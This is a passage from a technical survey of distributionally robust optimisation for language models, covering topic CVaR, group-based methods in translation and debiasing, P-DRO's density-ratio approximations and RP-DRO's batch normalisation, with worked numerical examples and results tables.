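where p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives the sentence. Averaged over a topic, this is the KL divergence from the topic's true distribution to the model's. The subtracted part averages out to the topic's entropy, the lowest average log loss that any model could reach on it. In ERM the subtraction would change nothing, because the term does not depend on θ. In topic CVaR it varies between topics, so it changes which of them the adversary picks. Later methods for choosing pretraining data use a similar excess loss.

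But p(x | z), which cancels in the density ratio, also appears in the loss, and it is unknown. Oren and colleagues estimate each topic's entropy with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. This is a poor language model, so its estimates are too high. They argue that this is harmless if the error is the same constant c for every topic. The adversary's weights sum to one, so subtracting an extra c from every topic's loss lowers the objective by c whatever the weights are, and the best weights stay the same.

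Unequal errors have a different effect. Suppose the true entropies of the three topics are 30, 28 and 57. The model can then improve most on reviews, where its loss is 10 above the minimum. The table gives the adversary's weights for several versions of the loss.

| Loss that the adversary uses | Reviews | Sport | Politics | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 40 | 30 | 60 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
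| Log loss minus true entropy | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Log loss minus bigram estimate, 8 too high everywhere | 2 | −6 | −5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Log loss minus bigram estimate, 18 too high on reviews and 8 elsewhere | −8 | −6 | −5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

An extra error of 10 on reviews leaves the topic that most needs attention with a weight of 0. Smaller differences may do no harm, since the greedy assignment depends only on the caps and the order of the topics. For example, an extra error of 5 on reviews would leave the weights at 1, 0 and 0.

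Sentence length is a likely source of unequal error. The loss here is summed over whole sentences, so if a bigram model's loss is 0.5 too high per word, it is 5 too high on a ten-word sentence and 12.5 too high on a 25-word one. If news sentences are longer than review sentences, this error would move weight from news to reviews, which would happen to improve results on a test made up of reviews.

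### What topic CVaR achieved

Oren and colleagues trained Transformer language models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, mixed with varying amounts of newswire text, and tested them on other Yelp reviews. With Yelp alone, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 32. Adding nine news sentences for every Yelp sentence raised it to 43, although the training data still included all the same reviews. Topic CVaR lowered it by 5.5 points, about half of the increase. It performed nearly as well as a version that was given each sentence's source corpus, and it also improved results on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

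Having the adversary choose topics rather than individual sentences made the largest difference. When it could choose individual sentences at α = 0.2, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture, which Oren and colleagues attribute to worst-case sets full of disfluent text. With topics but no baseline, training was less extreme but concentrated almost entirely on news, which has higher entropy, and performance on Yelp worsened as the share of reviews fell.

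The right α depends on how much of the training data resembles the test data, which is usually unknown. A wrong choice raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. For instance, when the training data were all Yelp, using α = 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points compared with ordinary training. When Yelp made up a tenth of the data, every value that Oren and colleagues tried gave lower perplexity than ordinary training.

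In that last case, a test set of pure Yelp needs a ratio of 10, but the floor on α limits the ratio to 5. The test distribution therefore lies outside the uncertainty set, and the DRO guarantee does not cover the 5.5-point gain. The experiments date from 2019 and used at most about five million sentences, so the effects may differ in size for current language models.

The gains were uneven even within Yelp. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities to typical remarks about food and service, but ordinary training did better on some sentences about accidents and addresses. When the ratio is constant within each topic, a minority of sentences that the model predicts poorly gets no extra weight if the model does well on the topic as a whole.

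### Language pairs as groups

Language pairs are natural groups in machine translation, since the pair is known for every training example. In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) trained single models to translate between English and several other languages. They start with an objection to plain Group DRO. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has a loss of 1.0 on each. Group DRO selects the second model because its highest loss is lower, though few people would want it. With a chi-squared limit on the group weights, the first model is selected instead. For three equally large groups and ρ = 0.2, its worst-case loss is 0.64, compared with 1.0 for the second.

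They also change how the weights enter training, because multiplying gradients by large or small ratios also changes the learning rate, to which Transformers are very sensitive. Instead, they draw a new training set before each pass through the data, sampling sentences from each language pair in proportion to the adversary's weights, and then train on it as usual. They subtract baseline losses, which come from a model trained by ERM, with or without oversampling of the smaller languages.

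One experiment used about five million sentences in German (50%), French (36%), Tamil (10%) and Turkish (4%). The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard remedy for imbalance is to sample each language in proportion to its size raised to a power. A power of 1/5 increases Turkish from 4% to about 18% of the training data.

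| Method | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch DRO of Levy and colleagues | 20.24 | 17.81 |
| Group DRO, weighted gradients | 23.38 | 19.01 |
| ERM | 23.99 | 19.87 |
| CVaR over language pairs, resampled data | 24.52 | 19.82 |
| Chi-squared over language pairs, weighted gradients | 24.57 | 19.99 |
| ERM, power of 1/5 | 24.76 | 20.29 |
| Chi-squared over language pairs, resampled data | 25.06 | 20.72 |

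Plain Group DRO did worse than ERM, and the chi-squared set beat the simple sampling rule only when the data were resampled. Its final lead over that rule was 0.3 to 0.4 points, so how the weights were applied in training mattered about as much as the uncertainty set. Zhou, Levy and colleagues did not test Group DRO with resampling, because each pass would then train on a single language pair.

The adversary's weights also differed from what data size alone would suggest. In a set of TED talks, Korean had the most training data of eight languages, but the adversary kept its weight raised throughout, presumably because Korean is so different from English. Hindi had little data, but the adversary soon lowered its weight because the model had learned it well.

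As expected, unequal baseline errors distorted the weights given to different languages. When translating from English into other TED languages, the average BLEU was 21.46 for ERM, 22.08 for the chi-squared method without a baseline, and 22.21 with baselines from an ERM model. It fell to 21.37 when the baselines came from a model trained by sampling all languages almost equally. That model had trained on the few thousand sentences of the smallest languages so often that it had memorised them. Its losses on those languages were unrealistically low, which made the room for improvement look too large, so the adversary gave them too much weight. On the larger dataset, where this memorisation didn't occur, the same kind of baseline worked better than the ERM baseline.

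### When the groups cut across the problem

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, construct a case where Group DRO has no useful weights to choose from. A cue S and a label Y can each be 0 or 1, and at test time they are unrelated. The training data form two equally large groups, with shares as follows if each value of S is equally common in both:

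| | S=0, Y=0 | S=0, Y=1 | S=1, Y=0 | S=1, Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Balanced test data | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The cue matches the label in 75% of examples in each group, so it matches in 75% of any mixture of the two. A model that copies the cue has the same error rate in both groups, so Group DRO has no gap between them to correct. To match the test data, the density ratio must be 2 for examples where the cue and label disagree and 2/3 for the rest, and both kinds occur in each group.

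Group-conditional DRO can produce these ratios. It weights each example by the product of a group weight and a within-group weight, so the uncertainty set consists of distributions of the form q(z) · q(x, y | z). Zhou, Ma and colleagues report that the method was more robust than ERM and Group DRO in recognising facial attributes, judging sentence pairs and detecting toxicity, when the data were divided into groups in several different ways.

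Letting weights vary within groups brings back part of the problem with outliers. If group weights can rise by a factor of 5 and weights within a group by a factor of 2, a single mislabelled example can again have a ratio of 10. Without a limit on the weights within groups, the groups would no longer restrict the adversary at all.

Other researchers look for better groups, for instance by clustering a network's internal representations or by treating high-loss examples as a minority group. Another extension of Group DRO replaces ordinary mixtures of groups with affine combinations, in which some group weights can be negative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that this extension still fixes the distribution within each group.

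*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) also reweights within groups, to reduce stereotypes in language models. It fine-tunes BERT and related models, which learn by filling in masked words, on template sentences about gender, race and religion. A small additional network sorts the sentences into latent groups, giving more importance to the less common kinds of bias, and the training loss uses only the highest losses in each group. The models are scored on how often they prefer a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one, where 50% means no preference. On 157,076 sentences, the method reached 52.3% for BERT and 54.9% for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, compared with 59.2% and 65.1% for ERM.

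Topic CVaR did less well in these tests, at 58.6% for BERT, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to LDA's topics not corresponding to kinds of bias. However, their formula for topic CVaR keeps the highest-loss sentences within every topic, whereas the original moves weight between topics. Their formula for Group DRO weights each group's average loss by its share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average. Yet the Group DRO score for RoBERTa is 58.6%, more than six points better than ERM. Either the code differs from the formula or results vary a lot between runs, and they ran each method only once. We can therefore learn little about the original methods from this comparison.

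### Weights that depend only on the input

Another relaxation drops the groups and lets the ratio vary freely with the input x, but not with the label. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) uses this set. The adversary's weights then depend on the loss only through its average for each input, E[loss | x]. For CVaR, this average replaces the individual loss in the dual formula, which is otherwise unchanged.

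Letting the adversary reweight only by covariates protects the model from random label noise. Suppose readers would call one review positive 90% of the time, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9. The model can't do any better on this review. Its average loss is only 0.33, but its loss is 2.30 when the label is negative, and an unrestricted adversary would put more weight on those cases. Suppose every reader would call a second review positive, but the model gives that label a probability of 0.5. Its loss there is always 0.69. The covariate-only adversary can respond only to the average loss on each review, so it moves weight to the second, where the model can improve.

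Most inputs appear in the training data only once, with a single label, so nobody can observe their average loss over possible labels. Duchi and colleagues therefore require the weights to change smoothly with x, so that similar inputs get similar weights and chance errors in their labels partly cancel. Smoothness does not protect against a cluster of broken inputs, such as badly scraped web pages, because they lie close together and all have high losses.

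A covariate-only set may also achieve little for a sufficiently flexible model. It changes how often each input occurs but not the label probabilities for that input, so the best prediction for each input stays the same. Zhou, Ma and colleagues prove a corresponding result for learned features, provided that the training data cover every input that can occur. Reweighting then helps mainly when the model is too limited to fit all inputs well or when there are few examples of some kinds of input.

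A language model that assigns probabilities to whole sentences has no separate label, so a ratio that depends only on x can still be any function of the sentence. The smoothness requirement is then the only real restriction, and it needs a measure of distance between sentences. Michel notes that there is no obvious choice of measure.

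## Replacing the unknown data density with a fitted language model

One way to give similar sentences similar weights, without measuring the distance between them, is to let a language model set the weights. A language model uses the same parameters for every sentence, so it can hardly raise the probability of one sentence without also raising that of others like it. Parametric DRO (P-DRO), which Michel and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes such a network the adversary. Its uncertainty set contains the distributions that the network can represent and that are close enough to p:

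min over θ of ( max over ψ of E_ψ[loss] ), with KL(q_ψ‖p) ≤ κ

Here θ denotes the classifier's parameters and ψ the adversary's, q_ψ is the distribution the adversary represents, and E_ψ is an average under q_ψ.

Because the tasks are classification, the adversary needs a probability for each sentence-label pair. Michel and colleagues put a special token for the label in front of the sentence and have the language model predict both. This makes the uncertainty set wider than a set of topic mixtures and doesn't restrict it to covariate shifts. The set could include the earlier label-swapping distribution, whose KL divergence from p is about 1.76, which is within a limit of log 10.

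The obvious way to train the classifier would be to draw sentences from q_ψ and train on those. But a badly trained adversary would then produce gibberish or mislabelled sentences, and the classifier would have nothing else to learn from. Michel and colleagues therefore use only real training examples and weight each one by q_ψ/p. The numerator is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence. The denominator is the unknown training distribution. They replace it with q_ψ0, the same language model fitted to the training data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training examples as probable as possible. The classifier then minimises

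E_p[ (q_ψ/q_ψ0) · loss ]

The reference model q_ψ0 stays fixed. The adversary starts as a copy of it, so every weight is initially 1 and the first training step is an ordinary ERM step.

### The adversary's objective

The adversary is supposed to maximise what the classifier minimises. Exchanging p and q_ψ in the sum turns an average under p into an average under q_ψ:

E_p[ (q_ψ/q_ψ0) · loss ] = Σ p · (q_ψ/q_ψ0) · loss = E_ψ[ (p/q_ψ0) · loss ]

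Enforcing the limit κ exactly would mean moving the whole network back into the permitted set after each update, which is a hard optimisation problem in itself. Michel and colleagues use a penalty with a fixed temperature τ instead:

E_ψ[ (p/q_ψ0) · loss ] − τ · KL(q_ψ‖p)

This is the penalised objective behind the exponential tilt, except that (p/q_ψ0) · loss has taken the place of the loss. The same derivation carries over, with Z again the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the objective becomes

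−τ · KL(q_ψ‖q*) + τ · log Z, where q* = p · exp((p/q_ψ0) · loss/τ) / Z

Only the first term depends on ψ, so the adversary should get as close to q* as possible. It can't do this directly because p appears twice in q*, once in front of the exponential and once inside it. Three changes make the problem solvable.

The first is the fixed-ratio assumption. Michel and colleagues treat p/q_ψ0 inside the exponential as a constant. If the ratio is c for every example, exp(c · loss/τ) is an ordinary exponential tilt with temperature τ/c, and since τ has to be tuned anyway, c can be set to 1. The target is then p · exp(loss/τ)/Z. (If p and q_ψ0 cover the same sentences, c has to be 1, because both sum to one. It can be larger on real text only if the reference model wastes probability on text that never occurs.)

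Next, they reverse the KL divergence and minimise KL(q*‖q_ψ) instead of KL(q_ψ‖q*). The original direction requires averages over sentences drawn from q_ψ, whose gradients vary wildly from sample to sample. It also requires the value of p at each of those sentences. Nobody can substitute the training sample for p there, since a language model gives some probability to every possible sentence, including those outside the sample, and the divergence would be infinite. In the reversed direction,

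KL(q*‖q_ψ) = (a term without ψ) − (1/Z) · E_p[ exp(loss/τ) · log q_ψ ]

The density p now appears only in an expectation, which can be estimated from the training examples. The adversary's task is now ordinary language-model training with more weight on examples with a high loss.

Michel and colleagues call reversing the KL divergence "a rather crude approximation". If the network can represent q* exactly, both directions have the same solution. Otherwise they give different approximations. KL(q*‖q_ψ) is large when the adversary gives too little probability to any of the text that q* covers, so the adversary tends to spread its probability over all the difficult text. Under the original direction, it can concentrate on one part of that text.

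Finally, P-DRO replaces Z with its running average over the last k mini-batches. This reduces the error in Z and makes hard batches move the adversary further than easy ones. With a separate Z for each batch, they would move it about equally far.

A training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real examples and compute the classifier's loss on each.
2. Compute q_ψ and q_ψ0 for each example, and update the classifier on the average of (q_ψ/q_ψ0) · loss.
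3. At the same time, update the adversary to raise the average of exp(loss/τ) · log q_ψ, divided by the running value of Z.

There is no guarantee that this converges, or even that the game has an equilibrium when both players are neural networks.

After these changes, the adversary's target is exactly the worst case of nonparametric DRO with a KL penalty. An adversary that reached this target would give a mislabelled example the same weight as nonparametric DRO does, so any advantage of P-DRO must come from the adversary's inability to reach it. Because the adversary is a network that has to raise the probability of whole kinds of sentences, it will respond more easily to a pattern in the losses than to one bad label.

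### A test of the fixed-ratio assumption

The assumption is easy to check on a small example with invented numbers. Training text comes in three types, the reference model is slightly wrong about how common each type is, and τ = 1.

| | Common | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reference model q_ψ0 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Classifier's loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
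| True ratio p/q_ψ0 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Target with the ratio set to 1 | 83.2% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Target with the true ratios | 66.8% | 8.6% | 24.5% |

The reference model fits the data very well on average. KL(p‖q_ψ0) is below 0.005, which would raise perplexity by about half a percent if each example were a single token. But the ratio for the rare type is 2, and because the ratio appears inside an exponential, it raises that type's share of the target from 6.8% to 24.5%.

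The smaller figure is correct, because the exact solution to the original problem is the ordinary exponential tilt, which doesn't involve a reference model. The ratio p/q_ψ0 entered the target only because the classifier's objective already used q_ψ0 in place of p. The assumption that this ratio equals 1 is false, but it removes the error introduced by that substitution and so gives the right answer.

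The classifier's weights are another matter, since they still have q_ψ0 in the denominator. If the adversary matches the 6.8% target exactly, the weights are 0.90, 1.43 and 6.79 for the three types, while the correct weights q*/p are 0.92, 1.25 and 3.39. Averaged over the training data, they come to 1.064 instead of 1, and the rare type gets 12.8% of the total weight, almost twice its proper share. (Had the adversary used the true ratios, the two errors would have compounded, with an average weight of 1.24 and 39% of the total on the rare type.)

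The same error affects the estimate of the adversary's divergence from p, which Michel and colleagues use to reject extreme adversaries when choosing between models. The true divergence of the 6.8% target from p is 0.04, but computing it with q_ψ/q_ψ0 instead of q_ψ/p gives 0.22.

But the example assumes that the adversary is perfect and the reference model is not, although both are the same network trained on the same text. Suppose the adversary misjudges its own target just as q_ψ0 misjudges p, so that the probability it gives to each type is off by the factor q_ψ0/p. After rescaling to sum to one, its probabilities are 87.5%, 9.0% and 3.5%. Dividing by q_ψ0 gives weights of 0.95, 1.28 and 3.49, all of them 2.9% above the correct values. The rare type again has exactly 6.8% of the total weight, and the extra 2.9% only makes the classifier's learning steps slightly larger. In general,

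if q_ψ = c · q* · (q_ψ0/p), then q_ψ/q_ψ0 = c · q*/p

so errors that the two models share cancel, however large they are.

P-DRO therefore requires only that the adversary and the reference model make the same errors, not that p/q_ψ0 be constant. They do at the start, because the two models are identical. Later, the adversary keeps training on text where the classifier's loss is high and may well learn to predict that text better, while the reference model keeps its original errors. The errors would then cancel least completely for the training examples with the largest weights. In the example, the rare type's weight would drift from 3.49 towards 6.79.

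### How language models misjudge rare text

Because p is unknown, it is hard to measure how far p/q_ψ0 is from constant on real text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by training a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating its output as an artificial language, so that they could compute the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on another 500,000 sentences.

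Both Transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent architecture) gave these sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. In P-DRO's notation, p/q_ψ0 is above 1 and rises as text becomes rarer, as in the three-type example. Training on more sentences, up to 30 million, reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off before the error was gone.

When LeBrun and colleagues repeatedly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced random tokens in test sentences, the models gave the damaged versions too much probability. The missing probability had not gone to common sentences. This is the case in which the ratio can exceed 1 on all real text. A constant shortfall would do no harm, but one that varies with a sentence's rarity changes the relative weights, unless the adversary has the same shortfall.

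The ratio may be closer to constant for the weights that the classifier trains on, because P-DRO computes them on the same sentences to which it fitted q_ψ0. A GPT-2 model's error on its own training sentences fell almost to zero around the fifth pass through the data, for rare and common sentences alike. Model selection, however, uses the same ratio on held-out validation sentences, where LeBrun and colleagues found that the gap between rare and common text remained.

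LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial language is probably less structured than English. They expect this to make it easier to learn, particularly for a model of the same type as the one that generated it, so the errors on real text could well be larger.

### The precedent and the LSTM adversary

Michel and colleagues defend the fixed-ratio assumption with a precedent and an experiment. The precedent, which Michel repeats unchanged in his thesis, is topic CVaR, where Oren and colleagues assume that the baseline model's error is the same for every topic. Michel and colleagues describe their own assumption as closely related. But the topic CVaR assumption applies only to the average error in each of ten topics. The baseline can be far too high on one review and far too low on the next, provided the errors even out, whereas p/q_ψ0 has to be the same for every sentence. A constant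 error also changes nothing in topic CVaR, but in P-DRO it multiplies the loss and so changes the temperature. The success of topic CVaR is therefore weak support for the stronger assumption.

Michel and colleagues normally use a six-layer Transformer as the adversary. They train it on Wikipedia articles before fitting it to each dataset, because the datasets are too small to train a good language model on their own. On BiasedSST, it reaches a perplexity of 49.8. They then replaced it with a one-layer LSTM as both adversary and reference. The LSTM was a much worse language model, with a perplexity of 227.0, but robust accuracy was higher, at 43.68% compared with 34.98% for the Transformer.

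This result rules out the explanation that P-DRO works because q_ψ0 approximates p well. At these perplexities, the LSTM's probability for a typical ten-token sentence is lower than the Transformer's by a factor of (227/49.8)¹⁰, or about four million. For twenty tokens the factor is about 15 trillion. So p/q_ψ0 must be enormous for the LSTM and vary greatly with sentence length. P-DRO still worked with the LSTM, which makes sense only if most of the error cancels between the adversary and the reference model.

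The experiment does not show that the LSTM is the better adversary. The standard deviations over runs were 4.93 points for the LSTM and 9.39 for the Transformer, so the 8.7-point difference between their averages over a few runs could be due to chance. The two adversaries also went through different hyper-parameter searches.

A poor language model also does unusually little harm on BiasedSST. The adversary reads the label before the sentence, so the group depends only on the label and whether the next words are "so ,". The reference model should give this opener a probability of 5% after a positive label. If the adversary raises this to 50% and changes nothing else, the ratio is 10 for positive sentences with the opener and 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 for those without it. These weights turn the training data into the balanced test data. q_ψ and q_ψ0 give all the later words the same probabilities, which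 cancel in the ratio however inaccurate they are. Dialect, by contrast, shows up throughout a tweet, and Michel and colleagues report no LSTM adversary for the toxicity data.

### Results

The main comparison uses BiasedSST and the two collections of toxic tweets. Only Oracle DRO uses group labels for training or model selection. The table shows robust accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | BiasedSST | DWMW17 | FDCL18 |
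|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.15% | 53.19% | 19.57% |
| Topic CVaR | 5.18% | 45.26% | 16.48% |
| Nonparametric DRO with a KL limit | 28.11% | 54.13% | 17.54% |
| P-DRO | 34.98% | 69.06% | 30.25% |
| Oracle DRO | 67.71% | 74.50% | 55.23% |

P-DRO has the highest robust accuracy of the methods without group labels on all three datasets. The result on DWMW17 is the most convincing because the gain over ERM is almost 16 points, the standard deviation is only 1.70 for both methods, and average accuracy barely changes (69.69% against 69.44%). Nonparametric DRO gains less than a point there, although in theory both DRO methods optimise for the same worst case.

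On BiasedSST, P-DRO's worst-group accuracy is about 7 points higher than nonparametric DRO's, but its average accuracy is 8 points lower (84.21% against 92.45%). The standard deviation of P-DRO's worst-group accuracy is 9.39 points, so it is hard to say which method did better. On FDCL18, the standard deviation is 10.13 points for P-DRO and 7.00 for ERM, so the 11-point gain there is also uncertain.

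Part of the difference between P-DRO and nonparametric DRO may come from how they handle mini-batches. The nonparametric baseline computes its temperature and weights separately in each batch, which biases them. The P-DRO adversary stores what it has learned in its parameters, so the weight it gives a sentence doesn't depend on which other sentences are in the batch.

Michel and colleagues also tried selecting models with group labels on the validation data. On FDCL18, this raised P-DRO to 47.61% and nonparametric DRO to 43.13%, reducing P-DRO's lead from 12.7 points to 4.5. Nonparametric DRO had evidently been producing much better models than those selected without group labels. On DWMW17, P-DRO fell from 69.06% to 63.05%, although the labels should have improved selection. The worst group in a small validation set may contain so few tweets that its accuracy is mostly noise.

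### Which changes to the objective matter

Michel and colleagues built a problem simple enough to train with the adversary's original objective, to test whether that objective needed modifying. They drew 10,000 points in the plane from two clusters, one fifty times as common as the other, with a different boundary between the classes in each. A linear classifier cannot fit both clusters. The adversary is a round normal distribution whose centre can move but whose width is fixed. Its KL divergence from the reference model is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, so the limit on the divergence is easy to enforce by moving the adversary's centre back towards the reference model's.

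| Training method | Average accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.66 ± 0.10% | 49.75 ± 0.05% |
| Original objective, no KL limit | 49.97 ± 0.10% | 49.85 ± 0.10% |
| Original objective, KL limit | 76.63 ± 9.93% | 58.41 ± 9.25% |
| P-DRO's modified objective | 76.97 ± 0.43% | 64.32 ± 1.31% |

Without a limit, training diverged in every case and the classifier did no better than guessing. The KL limit helped on average, but the results varied greatly across the ten runs. The modified objective gave higher robust accuracy and was far more stable.

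P-DRO worked in this problem even though p/q_ψ0 is certainly not constant, since a single normal distribution cannot match two clusters. But the last row of the table combines the fixed ratio, the penalty and the reversed KL, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped. An adversary with two parameters is also very different from a Transformer that can single out individual sentences.

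Experiments on BiasedSST suggest that the temperature hardly matters. When Michel and colleagues made τ ten times larger or smaller than their starting value of 0.01, robust validation accuracy stayed between 39.7% and 44.7%. Changing the adversary's learning rate by the same factor in either direction lowered accuracy from 44.7% to below 29%. This is expected at such low temperatures. At τ = 0.01, a loss that is higher by 0.1 multiplies an example's factor by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the target puts nearly all its weight on the few worst examples. The adversary probably never gets near this target, so how far it moves from p depends mainly on how fast and how long it trains, and little on the penalty in the derivation. The constant c matters equally little, since it only rescales τ.

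### How hard density ratios are to estimate for text

Work outside DRO gives reasons to doubt that any method can estimate density ratios accurately for text. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that estimate each density and then divide from methods that estimate the ratio directly. P-DRO is of the first kind. In such methods, a small error in a denominator near zero becomes a large error in the ratio, and for sentences every denominator is near zero. If a model underestimates each token's probability by 5%, it underestimates the probability of a 20-token sentence by a factor of 2.8 and that of a 40-token sentence by a factor of 7.8.

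Direct methods usually train a classifier to tell samples of the two distributions apart. With equally many samples from each, a text that the classifier assigns to q with probability 0.9 has an estimated ratio q/p of 0.9/0.1 = 9. These estimates can become inaccurate when the distributions are very different. A classifier that outputs 0.99 where the correct probability is 0.999 makes very few classification errors, but its estimated ratio is 99 instead of 999. Researchers call this problem the density chasm and usually address it by constructing intermediate distributions and estimating the ratio in smaller steps.

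Amalanshu and colleagues prove that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. They consider the average of log(p₀/p₁) under a third distribution p*, a quantity that includes the KL divergence as a special case. Suppose we know p₀ and p₁ perfectly but have only N samples from p*. Then any confidence interval that is valid for every possible p* will, with high probability, have a width of at least

KL(p*‖p₀) + KL(p*‖p₁) − 2 · log N

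If the two divergences add up to 30, ten thousand samples still leave a width of at least 11.6, and more data helps very slowly because the bound depends on the logarithm of the sample size. For small divergences, the bound is uninformative. An adversary within log 10 of p falls in this range, so keeping the adversary close to p makes its weights easier to estimate as well as more realistic. The reference model may be much further from p. The perplexities on BiasedSST imply that, for a typical ten-token sentence, the LSTM's divergence from p is about 15 larger than the Transformer's.

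For text, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, call estimating the ratio from raw prompts "statistically and computationally infeasible". They want to attach reliable error margins to a language model's answers when users' prompts differ from those used for calibration. They convert each prompt into a vector of a few hundred numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. But they warn that the ratio for a new prompt can still be far larger than those of all the calibration prompts, in which case the margin grows to include every possible answer. They therefore replace the new prompt's ratio with a fixed value, by default the largest ratio among the calibration prompts.

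They base their conclusion on the dimension of the data and do not measure the error of any ratio on raw text. They also need the ratio between two collections of text that are both known only from samples. P-DRO has an easier task, because it can compute both q_ψ and q_ψ0 exactly and only has to give neglected groups more weight. Weights that are off by a factor of two could still do this, but they would not support the guarantee that the loss on every distribution in the uncertainty set stays below the training objective, since that requires the true ratio q_ψ/p.

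Another way to deal with small denominators is to mix the two distributions. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) points out that even for one-dimensional normal distributions, estimates of p/q can fall far below the true value where q is close to zero. It proposes dividing p by the average of p and q instead, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 2. The bounded ratio works well for comparing distributions, but it can't supply DRO's weights directly. Balancing BiasedSST requires a ratio of 10, which becomes 1.82 on the bounded scale, while a ratio of 20 becomes 1.90, so a small error on that scale would again cause a large error in the weight.

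P-DRO's reliance on two exact probabilities also limits where it can be used and makes it slow, because a language model has to compute a probability for every vocabulary token at each position in a sentence. Michel and colleagues (2022) list this reliance among the method's drawbacks, along with its many approximations and hyper-parameters, and instead train a network to output the ratio directly.

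## Learning the ratio with a network

RP-DRO, which Michel and colleagues published in 2022 as the successor to P-DRO, doesn't use a language model to represent the worst-case distribution. A network reads a sentence x with its label y and outputs a single score f_ψ(x, y), and the weight of the example is proportional to the exponential of that score:

r_ψ(x, y) ∝ exp(f_ψ(x, y))

The exponential keeps every weight positive. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor, which normalisation removes, so only differences between scores matter. Reweighting BiasedSST to match its balanced test data requires a ratio of 10 for the rare examples and 0.53 for the rest, so the network only has to score the rare examples higher by log 19, or about 2.94.

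P-DRO needs a fitted language model to approximate the unknown density p. RP-DRO never computes the probability of a sentence. It needs only the weighted loss, E_p[r · loss], and the divergence, E_p[r · log r], which are both averages that can be estimated from the training examples. It therefore avoids the fixed-ratio assumption and the errors that must cancel in P-DRO. The adversary can also be any network with one output, so the method can be used on images, where Michel and colleagues found generative adversaries too slow to train.

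Unlike a language model's probabilities, which sum to one by construction, an ordinary network's scores are not guaranteed to be normalised, so training must enforce the condition E_p[r] = 1.

### Keeping the average weight at 1

The exact solution is to divide exp(f_ψ) by its average over the whole training set. This is easy with a few group weights, but with a network it requires running the adversary on every training example at every step. For 100,000 tweets and batches of 64, that is more than 1,500 times the batch size.

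Michel and colleagues tried two cheaper methods. Self-normalisation subtracts a penalty from the adversary's objective:

β · ( log( (1/n) · Σ r_ψ(x_i, y_i) ) )²

The penalty is zero when the weights in the batch average 1, and about 0.48β when they average 2 or one half. If β is too small, the adversary can raise the loss by inflating all the weights. If β is too large, the penalty also suppresses correct weights, because these average 1 over the training set but not in every batch. In BiasedSST, for example, the weights that balance the data average 0.53 in a batch of eight with no rare examples, and 1.71 if the batch has one. Only weights that all equal 1 average 1 in every possible batch, so the method approaches ERM as β grows.

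Batch-level normalisation applies a softmax to the scores in the batch, so that the weights always sum to one:

w_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The full objective on a batch of n examples is then

min over θ of max over ψ of ( Σ w_i · loss_i − τ · Σ w_i · log w_i )

Since w_i = r_i/n, the sum in the penalty equals (1/n) · Σ r_i · log r_i − log n. The first term is the KL divergence of the weights from uniform weights, and the constant log n does not affect the gradients. In a batch of eight, the sum runs from −2.08 for equal weights to 0 when one example has all the weight, so the divergence runs from 0 to 2.08.

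At each step, the classifier moves down the gradient of this objective and the adversary moves up it, both at the same time. For the adversary, the gradient with respect to the score f_i is

w_i · (a_i − ā), where a_i = loss_i − τ · log w_i

and ā is the weighted average of the a's. For the five sentences with losses of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 and equal starting weights, the gradients are −0.2, −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.4. They vanish when every a_i is the same, which happens when w_i is proportional to exp(loss_i/τ). This is the exponential tilt again. If the adversary could set every score separately, RP-DRO would therefore end up at nonparametric DRO. But, as in P-DRO, the network's shared parameters tie the scores of similar sentences together.

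Michel and colleagues compared the two methods on BiasedSST with τ = 0.1 and values of β from 0.001 to 10. Batch-level normalisation had slightly higher robust accuracy than the other method did with its best β. When they used group labels to select the models, the two methods performed equally well. Batch-level normalisation has no extra setting to tune, so they used it in nearly all their other experiments.

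### Rare groups in small batches

The softmax makes an example's weight depend on which other examples are in the batch. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1 and RP-DRO is identical to ERM. In a batch of n, no ratio can exceed n, so with batches of eight, no example can reach the ratio of 10 that balances BiasedSST.

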